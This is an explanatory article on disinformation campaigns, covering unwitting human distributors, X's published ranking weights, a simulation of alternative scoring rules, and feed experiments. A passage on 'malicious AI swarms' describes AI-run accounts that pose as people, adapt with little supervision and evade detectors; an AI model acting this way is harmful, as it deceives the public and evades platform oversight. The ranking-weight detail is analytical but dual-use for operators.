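# Social media manipulation: algorithmic amplification and the use of real people and their devices to spread disinformation

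## Who spreads disinformation, and why real people may be next

Social media manipulation is the organised and usually covert use of social platforms to influence public discussion. Foreign governments, domestic parties and politicians all practise it. Much of it involves disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive. It drew wide attention after 2016, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, used accounts in the names of invented Americans to join online arguments around the US presidential election. Platforms and researchers responded by hunting for fake accounts. Some researchers now expect operators to rely more on real people, some of whom will not know whom they are helping.

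### How a false story reaches a stranger

Suppose an operator working for a foreign government wants residents of a coastal city to distrust their council shortly before a vote. The operator writes that the council has known for a year that the tap water is unsafe, forges a laboratory report, and adds a real photograph of brown water from another country. Such mixtures of real and false material are common. In *Disinformation's spread*, a 2019 article in Nature, Kate Starbird points out that campaigns often put an accurate fact in a misleading context or mislabel a real photograph, so marking single posts true or false misses much of the problem.

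The operator is running an influence operation, an organised effort to affect public discussion while hiding who is behind it. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations into ten stages. In the earliest stages, operators get equipment and disguise it before they try to persuade anyone. The operator needs an internet address, an email address or phone number to pass the platform's checks, some accounts, and profile pictures that will not reveal that the accounts are fake.

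The water story goes up on a website that imitates a local newspaper. Researchers would class the site as a low-credibility source, a publisher that raters judge unreliable. They often count links to such publishers as a stand-in for false content, because nobody can check every article. Forty fake accounts posing as residents then post the link, leave worried replies and like one another's posts. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls this coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts or pages that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing.

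A recommendation system is the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees. It ranks posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as likes, reposts, replies and viewing time. If the forty accounts raise that prediction for the story, more people see it. Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure a post gets this way, which can be measured only against a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed.

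A father in the city now sees the post, believes it and shares it with other parents, adding that his own water smelled odd last week. Galaz and Daume, in *How algorithms diffuse and amplify misinformation*, describe four simplified ways in which a post can spread, and the father's post could involve all of them. His contacts pass it along (network spread). The recommendation system offers it to people with similar interests (algorithmic spread). Alarm makes people comment more, which the system picks up (affective spread), and the fake accounts keep sharing it (automated spread). Eventually a woman who has never met the father sees the story in her feed under the name of a real neighbour with years of ordinary posts, and nothing on her screen points to the operator.

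Researchers call this narrative laundering. Someone plants an invented story and passes it through intermediaries until ordinary people repeat it and its origin is no longer visible. The Russian operation Storm-1516 specialises in it. The story remains disinformation because its author meant to deceive, even though the father did not.

### What each distributor knows

Six kinds of distributor matter here, and the useful way to separate them is by what each one knows about the operation.

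| Distributor | Account or device | What the person knows | Unwitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator behind a fake account | An invented identity | The identity is false and the posting serves a campaign | No |
| Paid recruit who knows the paymaster | Usually the recruit's own | Who is paying, and for what | No |
| Recruit deceived about the paymaster | Usually the recruit's own | The task, but not whom it serves | Yes |
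| Supporter posting supplied text | The supporter's own | Someone else supplied the words | No |
| Ordinary user who believes the story | The user's own | Nothing about the operation | Yes |
| Owner of a hijacked account or device | The owner's own, under someone else's control | Often not even that anything is happening | Yes |

An unwitting distributor, in this strict sense, is a real person who spreads an operation's content, or whose device helps spread it, without knowing about the operation. The definition does not depend on whether the person believes the content, so a recruit who knows who is paying them is a witting participant even if they sincerely agree with every post.

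Organisers in Moldova have paid residents to post political material, and people in such a network may or may not learn where the money comes from. The clearest recent case of deception about the employer appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026. Russian operatives set up a supposed research centre on relations between India and Latin America and hired local people to work for it. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the company concluded that these employees did their research in good faith and did not know of the Russian connection. Their work made up much of what the centre published. The case is good evidence that such recruitment happens, but the employees lent credibility to a front organisation, and nothing indicates that they posted the operation's forged documents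 themselves. Nimmo and Hutchins describe a smaller deception, in which operators give unwitting individuals administrative rights over an operation's pages to help the pages survive.

Supporters who post supplied text are harder to classify. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term cyborg propaganda for the practice of many real people posting centrally directed, AI-written messages on their own accounts. A coordination hub, which is an app or organisation, sends them instructions and draft posts. The supporters know this, but the audience takes the posts for independent opinions. Supporters who don't know who really controls the hub would belong with the deceived recruits, so a single campaign can include both knowing and deceived participants.

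Ordinary believers are the oldest group. Lawrence Martin-Bittman, who defected from Czechoslovakia in 1968 and later became an academic, described the use of "unwitting agents" in a 1985 book on Soviet disinformation. In his day journalists were the main targets. Starbird argues that unwitting agents may form the majority of participants in an effective campaign, and that they add to the story as well as repeating it, as the father did with his remark about the smell. A University of Washington (2026) account of a more recent keynote by Starbird describes "participatory disinformation", in which public figures, influencers and ordinary people build a narrative together, sometimes without any foreign agents or fake accounts. Such cases may involve no hidden operation, so the strict definition does not fit them.

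The owner of a hijacked account or device may contribute no words or opinions. An intruder who takes over an account gains its name, history and followers. An intruder usually gains less from a hijacked device. It can serve as a residential proxy, a home device through which someone else routes internet traffic so that the traffic appears to come from that home. This may help a fake account get past a platform's checks, but it does not give the account an audience.

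### Wardle's warning and the argument that grew from it

Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher, gave an early warning about this in *Misinformation Has Created a New World Disorder*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. She wrote that people behind disinformation design content to make users so angry or excited that they spread it themselves, lending it their own social standing. She expected that as the tools for making and amplifying content became cheaper, it would become even easier to "weaponize users as unwitting agents of disinformation."

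Her most striking example is a pair of offline protests in Houston on 21 May 2016. Russian operators advertised them for the same place and time through two Facebook pages they ran, one for supporters of Texan secession and one for American Muslims. Real people turned up on both sides, while the organisers were thousands of miles away.

Wardle was writing about people who share on impulse. Her work does not fully make the case that operators will deliberately use real people, including by recruiting them or borrowing their devices. The argument below is reconstructed from several works, and no single author states it in this form.

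1. Recommendation systems give more exposure to posts that attract signs of real interest.
2. Platforms remove fake accounts.
3. Real people and home internet connections look trustworthy, to other users and to detection software.
4. AI makes it cheap to direct many people at once.

If all four hold, an operator who wants exposure has reason to shift some spending from creating fake people to using real ones.

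The first premise is broadly sound, but it doesn't address how far an operator can fake the signs of interest. The second is only partly true. In a 2024 test, researchers at the NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, bought fake engagement from commercial sellers and found that most platforms struggled to remove the accounts behind it. X did comparatively well, removing half of the accounts the researchers had identified. Removal can be quick when someone reports the accounts, as Taiwan's government did in November 2026 with nearly 2,700 suspected Chinese accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. Meta told Reuters that it had removed them and that its own systems had already disabled many (*Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*, Reuters via The Jerusalem Post).

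The third premise combines trust between people with trust by software. The best evidence for trust between people is an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US elections, which Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) discuss at length in *Maps Without Destinations?*. Messages about voting changed actual turnout, particularly through friends. Because the messages gave honest information about a civic act, the experiment supports the point about friends but does not show that lies spread equally well. The evidence for trust by software comes from the market in phone numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* explains that platforms now block many cheap virtual numbers, but a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier is much harder to tell from a normal customer's.

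Kunst and colleagues argue that coordinated campaigns used to become easier to detect as they grew, because thousands of participants had to work from templates and the identical wording gave the campaign away. A language model can now write a different version for every participant at almost no extra cost. Organisers must still find participants, keep them active and, in some schemes, pay them, and any recruit might talk to a journalist. Kunst and colleagues themselves describe recruitment as a bottleneck, which organisers try to overcome by rewarding users for data about friends and neighbours.

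The main objection is that AI cuts the cost of fake accounts too, so there is little reason to recruit a thousand people when software can imitate them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe AI swarms as sets of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in varied words, and adapt to responses with little human supervision. Their varied language and irregular posting times would defeat detectors that look for suspicious similarity. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) limits the term to accounts that persist, adapt and act collectively, so a large volume of AI-written political content is not enough to make a swarm. Fake accounts are also cheap to verify in some countries. In the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge, verifying one by text message cost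 an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, against $4.93 in Japan. The Cambridge team's own attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and over 90 percent with another.

This objection seriously weakens the argument. If AI lowers the cost of both methods, the fourth premise no longer favours real people, and the argument has to rest on detection and trust. Some evidence supports it on those grounds. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concluded that AI-generated content had probably not determined how much engagement posts received, and that the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more. A new fake account has no followers, however well written its posts are. But most ordinary people have few followers too, and a swarm could build an audience over months. Operators may well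 use both methods, and ordinary believers have a role in either, because Schroeder and colleagues expect people who mistake a swarm for public opinion to share its messages.

### Effort, reach, discussion and belief

Claims about the success of an operation often fail to distinguish between four things. Effort is what the operators do, such as opening accounts, writing posts and paying people. Reach is how many people see the content. A change in discussion means journalists, officials or ordinary users start talking about something they would otherwise have ignored. A change in belief means the operation changes what people think.

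Taiwan's complaint in November 2026 mostly documents the effort that went into spreading disinformation. Besides the batches of new accounts, officials told Meta that about 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos. They also described accounts that posed as ordinary Taiwanese and later announced that they would give up voting. Meta said that most of the accounts it removed had no followers and that none had posted about election topics. Both descriptions are consistent with a large effort that had so far reached few people.

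Many investigators rate an operation's reach on a six-step scale that Ben Nimmo published in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* places an operation in Category One if it stays within one community on one platform, Category Two if it spreads across several platforms or several communities, and Category Three if it does both. Mainstream media coverage moves it to Category Four, and amplification by celebrities or political candidates to Category Five. An operation reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or if its content calls for violence. The scale measures how widely content travels, which can differ from how many people see it. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes an operation that OpenAI put at the low end of Category Three even though most of its posts drew few views. The scale is also better suited to operations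 designed to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it underrates operations that quietly build relationships inside a community, which AI makes easier to run.

A false story can change public discussion even when few people believe it. The Russian operation in Latin America produced fake leaks that, Antoniuk reports, spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Denials also expose new people to the claims. Scientific American describes an earlier American case, from May 2019, in which someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, to make her seem drunk, and mainstream coverage undoubtedly brought the clip to many people who would not otherwise have seen it.

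The evidence that disinformation changes beliefs is the weakest. Schroeder and colleagues report that one percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the Internet Research Agency's content there in 2016, and that the agency's activity had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, which a measure of opinions about candidates could miss. Ordinary campaigning is not much more persuasive. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, whose best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect close to zero on candidate choice in US general elections.

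Langlois-Berthelot and Janin would apply an even stricter test, which is whether people behaved differently than they would have without the operation. Behaviour can change even when beliefs don't. The people who came out in Houston in 2016 may already have held their views, but the two Facebook pages gave them a time and a place to gather.

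## How a feed turns reactions into reach

The forty fake accounts in the water story help it only if their likes and replies lead the recommendation system to expect reactions from other people. How much each kind of reaction counts depends on a formula that most platforms keep private. Twitter, now called X, published its formula on 31 March 2023, along with much of the code behind its For You feed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the system as the standard kind that most major platforms use, and says that no major platform had released its formula before. X has since rebuilt the software, but the central calculation has the same form.

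### From 1,500 posts to a single score

In a 2023 blog post, Twitter described how its software selects posts for a user's feed. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,500 candidate posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. On average, half come from accounts the user follows, and the software chooses these mainly by estimating how likely the user and the author are to interact. To find the other half, it uses data on what the user's contacts and people with similar tastes have reacted to. It also sorts users and posts into about 145,000 overlapping communities, and the more a community's members like a post, the more closely the software ties the post to that community. So even before the main ranking begins, likes can affect who might see a post.

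A light ranker, which is a simple statistical model, does the rough sorting. Twitter describes it as part of the search for candidates, while Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, place it after the pool of 1,500 is complete. The surviving posts go to the heavy ranker, a neural network with about 48 million parameters that draws on thousands of facts about the user, the author and the post. For each post it produces ten probabilities, one for each kind of reaction the user might have. The system then combines them into one score:

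S = Σ wₖpₖ

Here S is the score of one post for one user, and k is a kind of reaction, such as a like or a reply. The probability pₖ is the heavy ranker's estimate, between 0 and 1, that this user will react in that way. The company chooses the weight wₖ to reflect how much it values that reaction. The system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results (Σ). Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed, after some filtering to keep it varied.

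The company can change the weights without retraining the model, and it did so soon after the release. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found the original weights in a text file. A reply counted 27 times as much as a repost, and a reply that the post's author answered counted 75 times as much. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new weights, including 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

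### Two posts compared

Suppose only these three reactions count. Post A is a resident's long explanation of how the council tests its water, and Post B is the forged story. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.305 | 0.135 |
| Post B | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.3175 | 0.275 |

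With the 2023 weights, Post A scores 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.025 = 0.305. Post B scores 0.0675 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.3175. The user is four times as likely to reply to Post A, and replies carry by far the largest weight, but Post B still scores higher because the user is more likely to give it quick reactions. If the company cuts the reply weight to 5.0 and changes nothing else, Post B scores about twice as high as Post A.

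The formula uses predicted reactions rather than counts of actual ones, so forty likes from fake accounts don't directly add to a post's score. They can still increase its reach if they bring it into more people's candidate pools, or if they lead the heavy ranker, which uses past engagement as one of its inputs, to predict more reactions from real users. How often operators manage this depends on how well platforms detect fake engagement.

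A higher score does not necessarily bring a proportional increase in views. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warns against reading this as two to four times the reach, because reach also depends on how users respond once they see a post, and only Twitter had the data to measure that.

### What X published in 2026

Elon Musk, who owns X, promised on 10 January 2026 to release the code of a new recommendation system within seven days and to update it every four weeks. The code appeared on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X had replaced the heavy ranker with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which it adapted from an early version of the chatbot Grok. The new system still used a weighted sum, but the published code left out the weights. The German media research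 institute Leibniz-HBI doubted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that partial code would clarify much, since it was unclear what role the Grok model played in choosing posts.

X added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Social Media Today lists most of the weights, using an analysis by Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson. Li and Gao independently give the same figure for replies and quotes. The viewing-time weight comes from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned guide whose author read the code with the help of AI.

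| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing time | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will do something, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as many readers concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to have any effect. If the system puts the chance that a viewer will report Post B at one in a thousand, the post's score for that viewer falls by 0.234, from 0.275 to 0.041. If it puts the chance at zero, the score stays at 0.275. A false story can therefore rank low for people likely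 to object to it and stay near the top for people likely to believe it.

JOPR also describes adjustments outside the basic sum, several of which affect whether an operator would rather use a stranger's account or a friend's. The system multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. If the two follow each other, the reply weight for the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20. With Post A's probabilities, these rules give a score of 0.435 when the author is a mutual contact and about 0.101 when the author is a stranger. Separate rules decide whether a post may appear at all, and the system skips 26 of these checks when the viewer follows the author.

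The bonus doesn't apply to reposts, and reposts by followed accounts get the same 0.75 discount as posts by strangers. This limits what operators gain when friends pass a story along. The father in the water story would gain more reach by writing his own post about the smell than by reposting someone else's. The system can also lift one post to around fifteenth place in a feed, chosen from posts with fewer than 1,000 views by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. This gives new or unknown accounts an occasional chance to be seen, whether or not real people run them.

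The August release was far more complete than the earlier ones. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and that outsiders can run the ranker themselves. X also began to let users who post regularly download a file showing whether its systems had labelled their account or posts. But researchers still lack full access to records of what X showed to whom, and several Slashdot commenters pointed out that nobody outside the company can confirm that the live feed runs on the published settings. Those settings may already have changed. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two more changes, which would make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies.

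TikTok and Meta disclose less than X. In 2020, TikTok published a general explanation of its For You feed, which lists interactions with videos, information about the videos, and device and account settings. It describes watching a longer video to the end as a strong signal but gives no number for it. In 2023, Meta began publishing "system cards" for Facebook and Instagram, which describe the predictions behind different parts of each app and give examples of the signals used, but not a full set of weights. Allen noticed that Twitter's heavy weighting of replies resembled "meaningful social interactions", a measure that Facebook had used to rank posts. Findings about X's formula may therefore apply to other platforms in general terms, but nobody outside those companies can do the same calculations for them.

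### Does adding up reactions favour unreliable sources?

Li and Gao argue that the problem is adding predicted reactions together, whatever the weights. They separate likes and reposts, which take one click, from replies and quotes, which require writing. In a weighted sum, enough predicted clicks can always make up for a lack of predicted writing, as they did for Post B. They call this engagement fungibility, meaning that one kind of reaction can replace another at a fixed rate.

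The rate between a quick reaction j and a slower reaction i is wⱼ/wᵢ, the weight of the quick one divided by the weight of the slower one. A like was worth 1/27 of a reply under the 2023 weights and is worth 1/10 under those of August 2026. Li and Gao prove that any scoring rule with fixed rates ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. The company can alter the rate by changing the weights, but it would have to use a different kind of formula to remove it.

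This would help unreliable sources if their posts draw more clicks and fewer written responses. To check, Li and Gao used a public collection of about 40 million posts on the 2024 US election, which researchers had gathered by keyword between May and November that year. Li and Gao labelled posts by the websites linked in them, using a list of low-credibility sources and a list of mainstream news outlets. Only 2.2 percent of posts linked to a site on either list.

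The paper then compares low-credibility and mainstream posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0 percent of all replies, reposts and quotes on the low-credibility posts, against 46.4 percent on the mainstream ones. The low-credibility posts averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, while the mainstream posts averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts. Both averaged about eight likes. This comparison uses real reactions and is the firmest evidence in the paper.

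Li and Gao built a simulation because they could not experiment with X's formula directly. They trained a small version of the 2023 heavy ranker on the election data, with 18 inputs instead of several thousand and four predicted reactions instead of ten. X had published no weight for quotes in 2023, so they set it at 2.0. The simulator gives each post a number of exposures in proportion to its score, then draws random reactions from the predicted probabilities. Li and Gao tuned it to match the reply counts in the data and ran it on 2,500 posts of each type, changing only the scoring formula between runs.

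Their preferred replacement is a threshold gate, which holds back a post's score unless the ranker expects enough replies and quotes:

S_gate = S × σ((S_slow − θ)/c)

S_slow is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and c sets how sharply the gate opens. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when S_slow equals θ. With θ = 0.15 and c = 0.05, which suit the small invented probabilities above, Post A keeps 92 percent of its 2023 score and Post B keeps 16 percent. Post A then ranks higher, with a score of 0.280 against 0.051 for Post B.

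Li and Gao subtracted the average exposure of mainstream posts from that of low-credibility posts and recorded how much each formula changed the difference. The threshold gate changed it by −37.8 exposures per post, in a simulation where a post with a median score gets about 101. Two other gates changed it by −16.1 and −2.6, while halving the reply weight raised it slightly, by 1.5. None of the 2,083 combinations of weights they also tried achieved even 80 percent of the threshold gate's effect. When they tested X's August 2026 weights for replies and quotes, the order of posts barely changed and the difference between the two groups did not change significantly. The large swing between Post A and Post B therefore shows how a cut in the reply weight can affect one pair of posts, but it is a poor guide to the effect on the whole feed.

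On X, low-credibility posts received on average about a third as many views as mainstream ones, and the simulation reproduced this closely. The gate therefore extends a lead that mainstream sources already had. Li and Gao describe it as narrowing a gap between unreliable and reliable sources, which could give the impression that unreliable ones were ahead. They acknowledge that low-credibility posts do not necessarily get more engagement overall. They claim that these posts get more exposure than they would under a rule that required replies and quotes, which is much weaker than the paper's title suggests.

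The effect is also smaller when total exposure stays fixed, as it roughly does in a real feed where users have limited time. At the standard threshold, the share of exposure going to low-credibility posts fell by 5.0 percent and the share going to mainstream posts rose by 3.9 percent. Because the two shares make up the total, these figures imply that the low-credibility share fell from about 44 percent to about 42 percent. A stricter threshold increased the relative reduction to about 8 percent. Expected engagement rose in both cases, so the gate might do a platform little harm.

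But the gate left the highest-scoring tenth of posts unchanged, and on X the most-viewed tenth of the labelled posts received 98 percent of the views. So the gate might do very little about a false story that is already popular.

Two of Li and Gao's own tests cast doubt on their explanation. If low-credibility posts do well because clicks substitute for writing, giving likes and reposts a weight of zero should remove most of the benefit, but it had only 6.9 percent of the gate's effect. Li and Gao also built a placebo gate that required likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes. Its effect was 12.1 exposures smaller than the original gate's. If the comparison is with the main result of 37.8, the placebo still produced about two-thirds of the effect. Li and Gao rightly stress that the two gates pushed down opposite kinds of posts, but much of the shift in exposure seems to come from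 any gate that favours posts with high predicted engagement, and mainstream posts had higher predicted engagement.

The result held in all 46 robustness checks, which included retraining the ranker, replacing it with a transformer and redefining which reactions count as quick, so the finding is unlikely to depend on one arbitrary setting. The checks are weaker evidence about the real platform, because they all used the same simulator and election data. Twenty of the checks combined two others, and three varied the number of simulated users, which could not affect the outcome.

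#### Sources, claims and angry replies

Posts can link to unreliable websites and still be accurate, or be false without linking to anything, so Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 of the labelled posts. The gate pushed misleading posts down slightly less than the others. They got the same result with 851 posts that had attracted Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. Li and Gao therefore say that the gate is not a misinformation detector. It pushed misleading posts down further only when they added a classifier that analyses the text, which they present as a proof of concept.

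One plausible reason is that people argue with false claims, and arguing produces replies. Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought because it takes effort to write, but writing an insult also takes effort. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who reported their personal values and shared their feeds with researchers. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely than matching posts to reach the For You feed, and users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) cites the study's first author, Ziv Epstein, as saying that replies made up less than seven percent of interactions but carried far more weight than likes.

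X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely confirmed this. Bier wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of users seeing ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. X responded with the bonus for mutual contacts. Bier called it a "15x boost", but by JOPR's reading the code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which quadruples it. Bier also said that ragebait had since fallen by an order of magnitude, but Engadget's writer saw no such improvement in their own feed.

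A gate that requires replies could reward provocation if many of those replies are angry. Li and Gao expect their gate to be harder to manipulate than the present formula because replies take more effort to fake than likes. Language models have weakened that argument by making varied replies easy to produce. If a platform adopted the gate, the operator in the water story would have a reason to make the forty accounts write more replies.

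### How ranking changes what people post

So far, this section has considered only how ranking changes the order of a fixed set of posts. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), the communication researcher David Clementson argues that ranking also changes which posts are available to see over time, because the people who post learn which messages it rewards.

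Clementson compares the feed to a selection environment. Suppose a local campaigner writes a careful post about water testing and an alarmed one about poisoned children, and the alarmed one gets ten times the views. The campaigner may write more posts like it, and others may copy the style. This can happen without anyone knowing the weights or intending to deceive, because people who dislike the style can post less while those who do well from it continue. The next time the software gathers its 1,500 candidates, more of them will be alarming, so even a user with a purely chronological feed could see more such posts from the accounts they follow.

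This would also help explain why experiments that change users' feeds for a few months sometimes find little effect on their opinions. These experiments compare people who see different selections of posts, but all of the posts come from a supply that years of ranking have already shaped. Ranking could therefore have a large effect on public discussion even if changing a person's feed has only a small effect on their opinions.

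Clementson's article is a commentary, so it gives a reason to study the supply of posts but doesn't measure how much ranking has changed it. There are signs that people do respond to the incentives. Within about a week of the August 2026 release, Social Media Today advised companies that the best way to reach more people on X was to write posts that users would share, because copying a link carried the highest weight. An influence operation can use the same table, and unlike most ordinary users, it can try twenty versions of a story through different accounts and keep the one that spreads.

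The release also allows a rough test of the argument. If users learn from ranking, posts that urge readers to copy and send a link should have become more common on X after 13 August, especially among accounts that depend on reach for income. Researchers would have to separate any such increase from the effects of the new ranking rules Musk announced in October.

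## What experiments and audits show about feeds

The published weights show how X scores a post, and Li and Gao's simulation suggests how a different formula would reorder the feed, but neither shows how the feed affects its readers. Researchers have studied that through experiments and audits. In an experiment, they randomly assign users to different feeds and compare the users afterwards. In an audit, they record what a feed shows to real people or test accounts, usually without measuring any lasting effect on opinions.

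### Choosing a baseline

The amount of amplification researchers find depends partly on their baseline. Most use a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Others compare one ranking rule with another, which gives more information about what a platform could change. Researchers can also ask users which posts they want to see and use their answers as the baseline.

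Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with both a chronological feed and users' stated wishes. In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all of the tweets in random order, saying whether each political tweet attacked the other side, how each tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

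The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much results normally vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. The results were broadly similar when GPT-4 labelled the same tweets.

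Overall, users valued tweets in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06), but they valued the ranked feed's political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. For political tweets, then, the ranking was better at finding posts people would react to than posts they wanted to see.

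Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted. It contained less anger and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as in Twitter's ranked feed. An operator who writes for one political camp might therefore lose little if a platform ranked posts by what users say they want. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets did much better, although twenty tweets are too few to show what a platform could do with all the posts available to it.

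Past ranking also shapes chronological feeds, because it affects which accounts people follow and, if Clementson is right, what those accounts post. Comparing a chronological feed with a ranked one on a single day could therefore understate ranking's full influence.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation. X let users choose between a ranked tab, For You, and a chronological tab, Following. The polling company YouGov recruited US adults who said they used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

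Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. The researchers analyzed these two groups separately, comparing the people in each who switched to the other feed with those who stayed. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people) |
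|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All four effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The issues in the second row include inflation, immigration and crime. About 25 percent of people who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched were also less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively.

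The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, and the one for Zelensky from 1.8 to 13.0. Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of a chance finding, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Turning the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. This effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

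Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel about their own party and about the other one. The shift in opinions seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. However, the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

#### What the ranked feed contained

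Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each of their two feeds. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied about 27 percent of chronological posts but 11 percent of ranked ones. Political activists' share was about 22 percent in the chronological feed and 27 percent in the ranked feed, while entertainment accounts' share was 42 percent and 52 percent. The shares of conservative and liberal posts were also higher in the ranked feed, by 2.9 and 1.0 percentage points respectively.

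The software may have favoured conservative accounts for reasons other than their opinions. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the tweets that Milli and colleagues had collected and also found that right-leaning accounts gained the most from ranking. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Elon Musk had replied to or reposted them, and what kind of verification the account had. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 and the ranked feeds of 179.

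Accounts that paid for verification did no better than unverified ones, which fits Narayanan's warning about the score bonus for subscribers. The analysis is descriptive, so it doesn't prove that agitating posts caused the extra exposure. If they did, an operation with any political aim could write posts in the same agitating style.

### Why switching it off changed so little

Switching the ranking off had no effect, which surprised the researchers at first, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026). The estimated change in the index was 0.017 standard deviations, compared with 0.124 for switching the ranking on. A small sample can't explain the lack of an effect, because three times as many people took part in the comparison for switching the ranking off as in the one for switching it on.

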